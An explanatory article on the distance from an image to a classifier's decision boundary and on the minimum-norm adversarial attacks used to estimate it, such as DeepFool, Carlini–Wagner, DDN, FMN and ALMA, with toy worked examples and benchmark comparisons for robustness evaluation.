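# The smallest adversarial perturbation that crosses a decision boundary, and higher-resolution adversarial images built from preimages

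## The decision boundary and the distance to it

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ship" or "plane". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through many simple arithmetic steps whose constants come from training on labelled images. An adversarial example is an image that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a different label. A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each label, and the alteration moves the image across the boundary of its region. The size of the smallest such alteration is the image's distance to that boundary, though for large networks researchers usually have to estimate or bound it. A related question is whether the preimage of an output, the set of all inputs that produce it,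 could supply adversarial images with more pixels than the classifier takes in.

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture with n pixels becomes a vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ) whose entries run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour picture has three entries per pixel. Two standard test sets are MNIST, whose handwritten digits have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and CIFAR-10, whose small colour photographs have 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels and so 3,072 entries. "Resolution" here means the number of pixels, not sharpness or how finely a file records brightness. Files usually store 256 levels per entry, which is why perturbation sizes are often given as fractions of 255.

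### Scores, margin and boundary

For each label j the classifier computes a score fⱼ(x), and it returns the label with the highest score. If that label is i, the margin is

m(x) = fᵢ(x) − max over j ≠ i of fⱼ(x),

the lead of the current label over the runner-up. The margin is positive inside a region and falls to zero where the runner-up catches up. The points where it is zero make up the decision boundary.

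Definitions of the decision boundary differ slightly. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between labels i and j as the set where the scores fᵢ and fⱼ are equal. With ten labels, this includes points where a third label scores higher than both, so the classifier's label doesn't change there. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O’Leary, 2019) excludes these points by also requiring that no other score is greater. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) defines the boundary without comparing scores. A point lies on it if every neighbourhood of the point contains two points that the classifier labels differently. The last two definitions agree except in degenerate cases.

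The margin is measured in units of score, not distance. Multiplying every score by ten in a network's last layer multiplies the margin by ten without moving the boundary. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) calls the difference in scores the "class margin" or "logit margin", and calls the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction the "input margin". Here "margin" on its own means the difference in scores.

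### The minimum perturbation

The smallest change is defined relative to a norm, which measures size. Suppose a picture has three entries and the change to it is δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4). Two values change, so the ℓ0 size of δ is 2. Its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, is 0.7. Its ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length, is 0.5, and its ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute change, is 0.4. Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm, because doubling δ doesn't double it, but it is commonly called one. The choice of norm affects how the altered picture looks. Limiting ℓ2 or ℓ∞ tends to produce faint changes all over the image, while limiting ℓ1 tends to produce strong changes to a few pixels, like grains of salt and pepper.

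The minimum perturbation of x is the δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ label(x) and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

The last condition keeps every entry within its valid range, so that x + δ is still an image. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) point out in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* that the length of this δ equals the distance from x to the decision boundary. The top two scores tie on the boundary, and the label changes only beyond it, so there may be no closest image with a different label, just as there is no smallest number greater than 2. Yousefzadeh and O’Leary avoid this problem by looking for the closest point on the boundary. In practice, one can reach the boundary and then add a tiny extra step, as Chan (2020) describes in *Machine Learning I Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks*.

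Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first posed this problem for deep networks. They fixed an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the perturbation of least Euclidean length that makes the network label x as l while keeping its pixel values within [0, 1]. Because the exact problem is hard, they replaced the requirement that the label be l with a penalty that grows as the network's prediction moves away from l. They then minimised a weighted sum of length and penalty, and searched for a suitable weight. This would give the exact answer if the penalty were convex (shaped like a single bowl), but for neural networks it isn't, so the method gives an approximation.

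Szegedy and colleagues found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original for every image they tried, on every network. The average distortion was 0.0065 over 64 examples for AlexNet, then a large photograph classifier. For six MNIST classifiers it ran from 0.058 to 0.14, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel. Multiplying the MNIST figures by √784 = 28 gives Euclidean lengths of roughly 1.6 to 3.9. The largest figure belonged to a heavily regularised linear classifier that got 20% of its test images wrong, so a distant boundary does not indicate a good classifier. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), Szegedy and colleagues had been trying to see which features the networks relied on, and had expected the smallest changes to appear in the object or its background.

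Szegedy and colleagues noted that the smallest perturbation need not be unique, and later measurements suggest that many others are nearly as small. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, Paiton and colleagues searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. For a normally trained network, the perturbations became noticeable only after about the fiftieth direction.

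Szegedy and colleagues stated the targeted version of the problem, in which the attacker chooses the label to reach. The untargeted version accepts any label but the current one. The smallest perturbation that does this is the smallest of the targeted minima, so in principle the untargeted goal is never harder. In practice, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, warns that targeting each wrong label in turn sometimes works better than a single untargeted run, because many untargeted attacks lower the correct label's score while targeted ones raise another label's score.

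### Two kinds of attack, and a curve

A minimum-norm attack is an algorithm that searches for the minimum perturbation, and so estimates how far away the boundary is. A fixed-budget attack tests whether the boundary lies within a permitted distance ε. It looks for any misclassified image within that distance, usually the one on which the classifier is most confidently wrong.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary illustrate the difference with a 12-layer network they trained to tell ships from planes. For one image, a fixed-budget search with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 returned an adversarial image at distance 0.494, while the closest boundary point they could find was 0.178 away. They take this as a shortcoming of the fixed-budget method, which seems a bit harsh, since the search was only meant to find an adversarial image within 0.5. A more telling example is their second image, which lay 2.14 from its closest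 boundary point. A search limited to 0.5 would find nothing, and the result would be the same whether the true distance was 0.51 or 50.

Repeating a fixed-budget attack at different budgets gives an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of attack algorithms, does this by searching for the smallest budget at which the attack still succeeds.

Opinions have differed on whether a classifier is better tested with minimal perturbations or with attacks that use the full perturbation budget. Biggio and Roli argued that a real attacker has no motive to stop just past the boundary and will use the whole budget to make the classifier as wrong as possible. On this view, minimal perturbations measure a classifier's sensitivity, while confident errors measure its security. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), which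 they wrote with Pintor and Brendel four years later, introduces a minimum-norm attack and calls such attacks the better choice for evaluation, because a single run gives the accuracy at every budget. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Perfect attacks of either kind would give the same accuracy at each budget, since an image withstands budget ε exactly when its minimum perturbation is longer than ε. However, the minimum perturbation doesn't measure how confident the wrong answer can become.

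That equivalence is what produces the robustness–perturbation curve. Let d(x) be the length of the minimum perturbation for a test image x, and set it to zero if the classifier already gets x wrong. Then

ρ(ε) = the share of test images with d(x) > ε.

Suppose five images have distances 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5. The curve starts at ρ(0) = 4/5, the ordinary accuracy, and falls to ρ(0.3) = 3/5 and ρ(1) = 1/5 before reaching zero. A minimum-norm attack estimates each image's distance, and sorting these distances gives the whole curve. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each ε, or a separate search over budgets for each image.

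Some points on the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget can be worked out without running an attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same solid grey. A classifier must then give them all the same label, so its accuracy at that budget can't exceed 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes, and a paper that reports more has used a broken attack.

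An attack may miss the nearest misclassified image, but any misclassified image it finds proves that the boundary is at most that far away. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on d(x), and a measured curve lies on or above the true one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) draw a practical rule from this in *Adversarial Frontiers*. If a new defence's curve after an attack that uses little computation is already lower than an established defence's curve after an attack that uses much more, one can reject the new defence without further testing, because more attacks could only lower its curve. This is a sensible way to save computing time, but it doesn't quite prove that the new defence is weaker, because the established defence's curve is also only an upper bound and a better attack might lower it too.

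Public rankings are usually based on a single point on the curve, commonly a budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers at a range of ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. All ten of their classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, moved by at least two places in ℓ∞. How much this matters depends on where the curves cross. In ℓ∞ they found only one pair that swapped order above the standard budget, so most of the reordering there presumably happens at smaller budgets.

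### The linear case

For one family of classifiers the distance has an exact formula. Suppose there are two labels and the difference between their scores is linear:

g(x) = w·x + b.

The classifier returns one label where g is positive and the other where it is negative, and the boundary between them is the flat surface g = 0. The margin is |g(x)|. For now, the entries of x can be any real numbers.

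To land on the boundary, a perturbation must cancel the score, which means w·δ = −g(x). Hölder's inequality limits how much a δ of given size can achieve:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm with index q is called the dual of the norm with index p. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. Putting the two statements together gives ‖δ‖ₚ ≥ |g(x)| / ‖w‖_q, so nothing shorter can reach the boundary. It remains to find a δ of exactly that size. In ℓ2 one moves straight along w. In ℓ∞ one changes every entry by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and in ℓ1 one puts the whole change into the entry with the largest weight. Hence

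distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q.

Chan derives the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ cases in this way, and Franceschi and colleagues prove the formula for every p from 1 to ∞.

Take g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 at the point (1, 1). The score is 3 + 4 − 10 = −3.

| Size of δ measured in | Dual norm of w = (3, 4) | Distance | A nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 3/5 = 0.6 | (1.36, 1.48) |
| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 3/4 = 0.75 | (1, 1.75) |
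| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | (1.43, 1.43) |

The ℓ2 point comes from the step δ = −g(x) w / ‖w‖₂² = 3 × (3, 4) / 25 = (0.36, 0.48). Adding this to (1, 1) gives (1.36, 1.48), which is on the boundary because 3 × 1.36 + 4 × 1.48 = 4.08 + 5.92 = 10. Multiplying g by ten would raise the margin from 3 to 30 but leave all three distances unchanged. The formula doesn't cover ℓ0, but changing one entry is enough to reach the boundary, for instance by moving to (2, 1).

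The case in the ℓ1 row predates deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace the first adversarial examples to research on spam filters that began in 2004. Those filters were linear, with a weight for each word, and the attacks changed the words with the largest absolute weights first, to alter as few words as possible. One early defence was to train filters with more even weights. This lowers the largest weight in the formula relative to the score, so the spammer has to change more of the message.

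The formula can give the wrong distance when inputs are restricted to a valid range. If x₁ and x₂ were pixel values between 0 and 1, then 3x₁ + 4x₂ could never exceed 7, and no permitted change to (1, 1) would alter the label. If the values could go up to 1.45, the nearest permitted boundary point in ℓ2 would be (1.4, 1.45), about 0.602 away instead of 0.6. Ignoring the range can only make the distance too small, so the formula still gives a lower bound.

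With more than two labels, we apply the formula to the current label paired with each other label and keep the smallest distance. The label with the next-highest score may not have the nearest boundary. For example, if a label's score is 1 below the current label's and the difference in their weights has norm 1, the boundary between them is at distance 1. If another label's score is 2 below but the norm is 5, the boundary is at distance 0.4.

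### A boundary with three pieces

Even a very small neural network breaks the formula. Consider

g(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − 2.

This network has two rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, ·) and are the standard nonlinearity in image networks. At the point (−0.2, 0.5), the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.5, so g = −1.5.

Where both coordinates are positive, the boundary g = 0 is the segment x₁ + x₂ = 2, from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Where x₁ is negative, the first unit outputs zero and the boundary continues as the horizontal line x₂ = 2. Where x₂ is negative, the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 2. Each of these straight pieces has its own w and b. The weights that apply at (−0.2, 0.5) describe only one piece, so we can't tell from them whether another piece is nearer. Finding the distance requires comparing all three pieces, which the exact methods described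 later do.

The same network shows how definitions of the boundary can differ. If −2 is replaced with 0, g is zero on the whole quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is positive. The tied points then fill an area, but the definition that Burfitt and colleagues use includes only its edge.

To test the linear formula on a trained network, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary replaced w with the gradient of the score at the image and compared the result with the distance to the closest boundary point they had found. For images within 0.01 of the boundary, the formula gave about half that distance. For images farther away, it gave too small a distance, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more. Their search was not guaranteed to find the closest boundary point, though different algorithms nearly always converged to the same one.

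### Preimages

Preimages link this distance to the question of larger images. The preimage of a set of outputs under a function f is the set of all inputs that f maps into it. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) gives this general definition, and Burfitt and colleagues use it to define the region of a label as the preimage of that label. The length of the minimum perturbation is therefore the distance from x to the union of the preimages of all the other labels, within the valid range of pixel values. An attack has to find only one point of that union, preferably a close one. Describing the whole set is much harder, and *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* treats computing it exactly as intractable.

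A preimage can contain many inputs. In the small network, the preimage of −2 is the whole quarter-plane where neither coordinate is positive. For the function that averages two neighbouring pixels into one, the preimage of 0.5 contains every pair that sums to 1, such as (0.5, 0.5), (0.2, 0.8) and (0, 1). Each member of a preimage has as many entries as the function's input. Inverting the average therefore turns one pixel into two, while the preimages of a classifier that takes 1,024-pixel images contain only 1,024-pixel images.

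## Finding a small perturbation with gradients

An image with thousands of entries has too many directions to search one at a time. Someone with full access to the network can compute a gradient instead. The gradient of a score lists how fast the score changes as each entry of the image changes, so it gives the direction in which a small step has the most effect. Computing a score takes a forward pass through the network, and computing its gradient also takes a backward pass. Researchers often measure the computation an attack uses in "queries", meaning passes in either direction.

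Most of the methods below date from 2015 to 2024, and each fixed something that made earlier ones slow or inaccurate. Current evaluations run several of them and keep the shortest perturbation they find. We can compare the methods on the small network g(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − 2, starting from x = (−0.2, 0.5). In this example, the entries of x can be any real numbers. Lengths are in ℓ2 unless stated otherwise.

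### Repeated projection

The linear formula gives the wrong distance for most neural networks, but it can still supply the next step of a search. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, applied it repeatedly. At the current point xₖ, their algorithm replaces the network with its flat approximation and jumps to where that approximation reaches zero:

rₖ = −g(xₖ) ∇g(xₖ) / ‖∇g(xₖ)‖₂², then xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + rₖ.

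If the label hasn't changed, the algorithm computes a new gradient and jumps again. The jumps often end on the boundary rather than past it, so the algorithm finally multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02.

In the example, g is −1.5 and the gradient is (0, 1), since the first unit outputs zero whenever x₁ is negative. The step is therefore (0, 1.5). It moves x₂ from 0.5 to 2 and reaches the boundary at (−0.2, 2), which is 1.5 from the starting point. One step is enough here because this piece of the boundary is flat.

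When there are more than two labels, or distance is measured in another norm, DeepFool uses the matching version of the linear formula and moves to the nearest flattened boundary.

On one MNIST network, the average DeepFool perturbation was 0.20 times as long as the image and took 110 milliseconds to compute. The method of Szegedy and colleagues produced perturbations averaging 0.25 times the image's length and took over four seconds. On GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, DeepFool's perturbations were about 25 times shorter than those of the fast gradient sign method, which changes every entry by the same amount in a single step. The GoogLeNet comparison favors DeepFool because the sign method is meant to keep the largest change to any entry small, not the perturbation's Euclidean length.

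DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point. Each jump is the shortest one from the current point, not from the original image, so several jumps may add up to a larger perturbation than necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that the method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. It also ignores the valid range of pixel values. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) describes a successor, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, that addresses both problems. It computes each projection exactly within the valid range and adds a step biased back towards the original image.

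### A penalty and its weight

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the weighted sum that Szegedy and colleagues had used, and asked which penalty to put in it. For a target label t, their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0, max over j ≠ t of fⱼ(x + δ) − fₜ(x + δ)).

The second term is how far the target label's score is below the highest score, so it is zero once that label scores highest. They chose this penalty after testing seven on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, gave MNIST perturbations about a quarter longer. Its gradient was roughly half a million times smaller near the original image than at the closest adversarial example, so no single value of c could balance the two terms throughout the search.

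In the example, let s be the distance moved upwards from x. Until it reaches the boundary at s = 1.5, the attack minimises s² + c(1.5 − s), which is smallest at s = c/2. The search therefore stops too early at s = 0.5 when c = 1 and at s = 1 when c = 2, and it reaches the boundary only when c is at least 3. A larger c would do no harm here, but on a real network it makes the first steps go mainly towards the target label and do little to keep the perturbation short. Carlini and Wagner therefore used binary search to look for the smallest c that works. In their tests of the penalties, they tried 20 values of c for each image and took 10,000 gradient steps with each value.

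The attack keeps pixel values valid with a change of variables. It adjusts a new variable wᵢ and sets the altered pixel to ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1. It then rounds each pixel to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store. Rounding rarely mattered for earlier attacks, which made larger perturbations, but it can undo these smaller ones, so a further search repairs the image where necessary.

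The ℓ0 norm counts changed pixels and has no useful gradient, so the ℓ0 version runs the ℓ2 attack, restores the pixel whose change contributes least to the result, keeps it fixed, and repeats until the attack fails. In ℓ∞, a penalty on the largest change affects only one entry at a time, so the search swings back and forth between entries. The ℓ∞ version instead penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% after each success.

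On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner reported an average perturbation length of 0.17 for their attack and 0.85 for DeepFool. Two years later, *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reported 0.15 and 0.18, respectively, on a separately trained network of the same design. Carlini and Wagner had written their own version of DeepFool, while the later study used one from a public library, so much of the original fivefold gap may have come from the implementation.

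### Adjusting the radius

The search over c was expensive because the right value varies so much. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found best values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a 65,536-fold range. Their own attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), has no penalty weight. It keeps a radius ε and repeats three operations:

1. Take a step of length α along the gradient of the classification loss J: δ ← δ + α ∇J / ‖∇J‖₂.
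2. If the previous image was misclassified, shrink the radius to (1 − γ)ε. Otherwise enlarge it to (1 + γ)ε.
3. Rescale δ to length ε, add it to x, and clip the result to the valid range.

The attack returns the shortest perturbation that changed the label. With the published settings, a starting radius of 1 and γ = 0.05, the radius in the example grows for nine steps to 1.551, where the label changes. It then shrinks to 1.474, where the perturbation fails to change the label, and grows to 1.547, where it succeeds. This alternation continues, with each pair of steps multiplying the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, and after 35 steps the attack has a perturbation of length 1.502.

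On real networks this saved a lot of computation. The table gives the mean length over successful untargeted attacks, with the number of gradients per image in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.396 (54,007) | 0.154 (36,009) | 0.469 (21,309) |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.456 (100) | 0.150 (100) | 0.383 (100) |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.424 (1,000) | 0.148 (1,000) | 0.362 (1,000) |
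| DeepFool | 1.969 (98) | 0.180 (25) | 0.380 (41) |

DeepFool failed on a quarter of the MNIST images, and its mean excludes them. It did even worse against a network trained to resist attacks. With perturbations of up to 1.5 on MNIST, that network's accuracy was 93.1% against DeepFool alone, but 67.3% against the shortest perturbation that DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner or DDN found for each image.

DDN works only in ℓ2. Pintor and colleagues extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ with their Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN). DDN stretches every perturbation to length exactly ε, which hinders the search in norms that favour changing few entries. FMN shortens a perturbation only if it is longer than ε. It also follows the gradient of the margin m, because the cross-entropy loss in DDN can flatten out when the network is very confident. Its radius update has three cases:

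- No success so far: ε ← ‖δ‖ₚ + m / ‖∇m‖_q, the current length plus the linear estimate of the remaining distance.
- An earlier success, but the current image has its original label: ε ← (1 + γ)ε.
- The current image is misclassified: ε ← (1 − γ)ε, or the length of the best perturbation so far if that is smaller.

The factor γ decreases during the run, so the swings across the boundary get smaller. In the example, the first case immediately gives 0 + 1.5/1 = 1.5, whereas DDN needed nine steps to get past the boundary. A later variant, *HO-FMN* (2024), starts with an infinite radius so that the first steps can explore without a limit on the perturbation's size.

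In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, FMN generally ran faster than earlier attacks and found perturbations that were as small or smaller, except in ℓ2, where it performed about the same.

### Learning the weight during the search

Penalties have one advantage over a radius, which is that they work with almost any measure of size, including measures of how different two images look to people. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, kept the penalty but dropped the search over its weight. Their attack, ALMA, minimises

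D(x + δ, x) + P(h, ρ, μ),

where D is the chosen distance and h is a quantity that becomes negative when the label changes. The function P is a penalty whose slope at h = 0 is μ. After each step, the attack replaces μ with a value closer to the slope of P at the current h. The weight therefore rises while the image keeps its label and falls once the label has changed. The second parameter, ρ, makes the penalty steeper if the attack has had no success and is making little progress.

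With the quadratic penalty common in optimisation textbooks, the new weight is max(0, μ + ρh). In the example, with squared length as the distance, ρ = 2 and a starting weight of zero, the successive weights are 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625 if each minimisation runs to completion. They approach 3, which was the right value of c in the Carlini–Wagner attack. The distances are 0.75, 1.125 and 1.3125, approaching 1.5.

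Running each minimisation to completion was too slow for attacks on real networks, so ALMA updates the image and the weight together at every step. This made the weight fluctuate, and averaging it with its earlier values, nine parts old to one part new, shortened the final perturbation for one MNIST digit from 2.13 to 1.71. For h, Rony and colleagues used the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change this ratio, so very large scores alone can't disrupt the attack.

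Matyasko and Chau arrived at a similar method by treating the problem as a game between two players. One changes the perturbation to reduce a weighted sum of its length and a classification loss, while the other raises the weight on the loss if the label hasn't changed. Both take a gradient step in every round. The loss, log(1 + eᵐ) for a margin m, is smooth everywhere, unlike the Carlini–Wagner penalty, which has a kink at zero. Norms such as ℓ1 also have kinks, and for these the attack, called PDPGD, uses a "proximal" step. For ℓ1, this step moves every entry of the perturbation towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. With an amount of 0.1, the perturbation (0.5, −0.05, −0.3) becomes (0.4, 0, −0.2).

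σ-zero, an attack for ℓ0 from 2024, replaces the count of changed entries with a smooth sum of the terms δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ). If σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.001 counts as 0.001, so the sum is close to the true count but has a gradient. After each step, σ-zero removes all changes below a threshold, which rises after a success and falls after a failure. This avoids running a complete ℓ2 attack each time a pixel drops out, as the Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 attack has to.

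### Why the searches stop at 1.5

In the example, these ℓ2 searches from x can't find a perturbation smaller than 1.5, however long they run. The gradient is (0, 1) wherever x₁ is negative, so no step changes x₁. The searches stay on the vertical line through x, where the nearest boundary point is 1.5 away.

Searching along the boundary itself wouldn't help either. Near (−0.2, 2) the boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = 2, and a point (t, 2) on it is √((t + 0.2)² + 1.5²) from x. This distance is smallest at t = −0.2, so (−0.2, 2) is a local minimum. An exact calculation confirms that the diagonal piece of the boundary comes within about 1.20 of x. But a search that accepts only improvements can't get there along the boundary, because the distance first rises from 1.5 to 1.513 at the corner (0, 2).

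Starting from a different point can avoid the trap. At (0.1, 0.6), both units are active and the gradient is (1, 1). One linear projection from there leads to (0.75, 1.25), which is 1.21 from x, and further refinement can reduce that distance to 1.20. Carlini and Wagner chose extra starting points at random from a ball around x whose radius was the length of the best perturbation found so far. In the example, the radius would be 1.5, and both coordinates are positive in about 30% of that disc. Ten random starts would all miss this area only about 3% of the time. For a real image, nobody knows what share of starting points leads to the nearest piece of the boundary, and it may be tiny. Pintor and colleagues instead start from an image that already has a different label and use binary search to find where the line from that image to x crosses the boundary.

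Targeted runs help when the nearest boundary belongs to an unlikely label. In the earlier linear classifier, one label trails the leader by 1 point and its boundary is at distance 1, while another trails by 2 points and its boundary is at distance 0.4. The margin depends only on the runner-up, so an untargeted attack that follows the margin's gradient heads for the boundary at distance 1. A run that targets the other label finds the one at 0.4. DeepFool would also find it, because it compares the distances for all labels at each step, but this requires a gradient for every label.

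### Combining attacks

Because different attacks get stuck on different images, evaluators run several and keep the best result for each image. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, uses the standard combination, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and checks whether any of them changes the label with a perturbation within a fixed size limit. Two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which repeatedly steps along the gradient, brings the perturbation back within the limit, and halves its step size when progress stalls. The others are the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack and Square, which needs no gradients.

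AttackBench introduced a score that compares an attack with the best results from a pool of attacks. It takes the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image and plots the robustness–perturbation curve for these distances. An attack's score depends on how much more area lies under its own curve than under the pool's. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of the original images right and the pool's curve reaches zero at a budget of 2. An attack that never succeeded would leave an area of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If the pool's curve leaves 0.6 and one attack's leaves 0.7, the attack has removed 0.9 of a possible 1.0, so its score is 90%.

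In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used this score to decide how to divide a fixed number of queries among attacks. They tested the 30 defended classifiers from their rankings on 1,000 images each. The attacks were FMN, DDN, ALMA, σ-zero, PDPGD and its version without proximal steps (PDGD), and a new minimum-norm version of APGD. This version takes its first radius from the linear estimate, then shrinks the radius after a success and enlarges it after a failure, as FMN does. Each attack could use up to 1,000 queries per run. Besides the ordinary run, they made targeted runs for the nine most likely wrong labels and, for most attacks, five random restarts.

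The procedure divides the queries among runs greedily. It starts with none assigned, considers every way of giving one run more queries, and picks the one that raises the average score most per added query. It repeats this until no queries are left. Scionis and colleagues used 17 of the classifiers to choose the combinations and kept the other 13 for testing.

In every norm, the combinations used more than 70% of their 12,000 queries per image for restarts and targeted runs rather than long single runs. σ-zero and its variants received 8,500 queries in ℓ0, and the new version of APGD received 9,000 in ℓ1. DDN received none, but it isn't necessarily a poor attack, since others in the pool may find similar perturbations on the same images.

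The next table compares these combinations with AutoAttack on the 13 test classifiers. The last two columns count the classifiers on which each combination matched or beat AutoAttack, first on the score for the whole curve and then on accuracy at the standard budget.

| Norm | Mean score, AutoAttack | Mean score, 12,000 queries | Whole curve | Standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
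| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The whole-curve comparison probably favours the new combinations somewhat. AutoAttack gives only one point per run, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. Wherever the real curve falls below a line, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. The comparison at the standard budget avoids this problem but favours AutoAttack, because the combinations were not tuned for any single budget. At that budget, the combinations clearly won in ℓ2, lowering measured accuracy by 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack on average. In ℓ∞, the focus of most attacks and defences, AutoAttack was still ahead by 0.2 points. The number of queries AutoAttack used was less predictable, ranging from 192 to 7,006 depending on the classifier and norm.

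Scionis and colleagues also ranked the defences by the area under the whole curve, because the order changes with the permitted perturbation size. This ranking does not require choosing a perturbation size, but it still depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 classifier that ranked first in ℓ∞ was 13th of 20 in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. Another, trained against ℓ1 perturbations, ranked first in ℓ1 and third in ℓ0 and ℓ2, but 16th in ℓ∞.

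A score near 100% means that an attack comes close to the best result in the pool, which is itself only an upper bound on the minimum perturbation. If every attack misses the nearest piece of the boundary, as the ℓ2 searches from x did in the example, an attack can score 100% even though the distance it finds is too large. Strong attacks do miss perturbations at the standard budgets. For one ImageNet classifier in ℓ2, AutoAttack left an accuracy of 20.3% and the 12,000-query combination left 15.5%, so AutoAttack missed a permitted perturbation for at least 48 of the 1,000 images. For another in ℓ∞, AutoAttack left 32.2% and the combination left 33.1%, so the combination missed one for at least nine images. We can't tell from these results how many images both missed. The pool also consists entirely of gradient attacks, which can fail badly on a defence that hides or distorts its gradients,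 even if a search that uses only labels would succeed.

### Capped and weighted perturbations

A norm limits the total size of a perturbation but lets the attack choose how to distribute it. In the linear case, the shortest ℓ1 perturbation puts the whole change into one entry. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tests how much real attacks depend on such large changes to single entries. It keeps the ℓ1 budget fixed, at 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, and caps the change to any single entry. After each step, the attack moves to the nearest perturbation that satisfies the budget, the cap and the valid range of pixel values.

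In tests of three attacks on six ordinarily trained networks, a cap of 32/255 or less on the change to any entry preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate in all 18 combinations, with a median of 97%. The median reduction in the largest change was 80%. For example, ℓ1 APGD fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 96.0% of images without a cap and on 92.7% with a cap of 16/255. Under that cap, an attack must change at least 64 of the 3,072 entries to use its whole budget of 4. For these networks, many entries are evidently almost as useful to an attacker as the best few. Classifiers trained to resist attacks varied more, and no single cap suited all of them.

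The attack has to apply the cap during the search. Clipping the perturbation to the cap only after the search sometimes lowered the success rate by 88 percentage points, because the attack could no longer compensate by changing the image elsewhere.

In two of the 18 combinations, the attack succeeded more often with the cap than without it. For an ImageNet classifier, a cap of 4/255 raised the success rate from 63.5% to 67.3%. A cap could never raise the success rate of a perfect attack, since every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap. As Shirian and colleagues recognise, the cap must have made the search easier, so the uncapped attack had failed to find perturbations that were available to it.

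Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, change the measure of size itself. They developed their attack for particle physics, where each input value is a measurement with its own uncertainty σᵢ. A change much smaller than the uncertainty is entirely plausible, and a change many times larger is not. Their attack therefore minimises

(1/N) Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)² + β · (p(x + δ) − p₀)²,

where N is the number of inputs, p is the network's output for its original label, and p₀ is the value the attacker wants, usually zero. The weight β is normally 1. There is no search for a weight that forces the label to change, so if every successful perturbation is too implausible, the attack leaves the label as it was.

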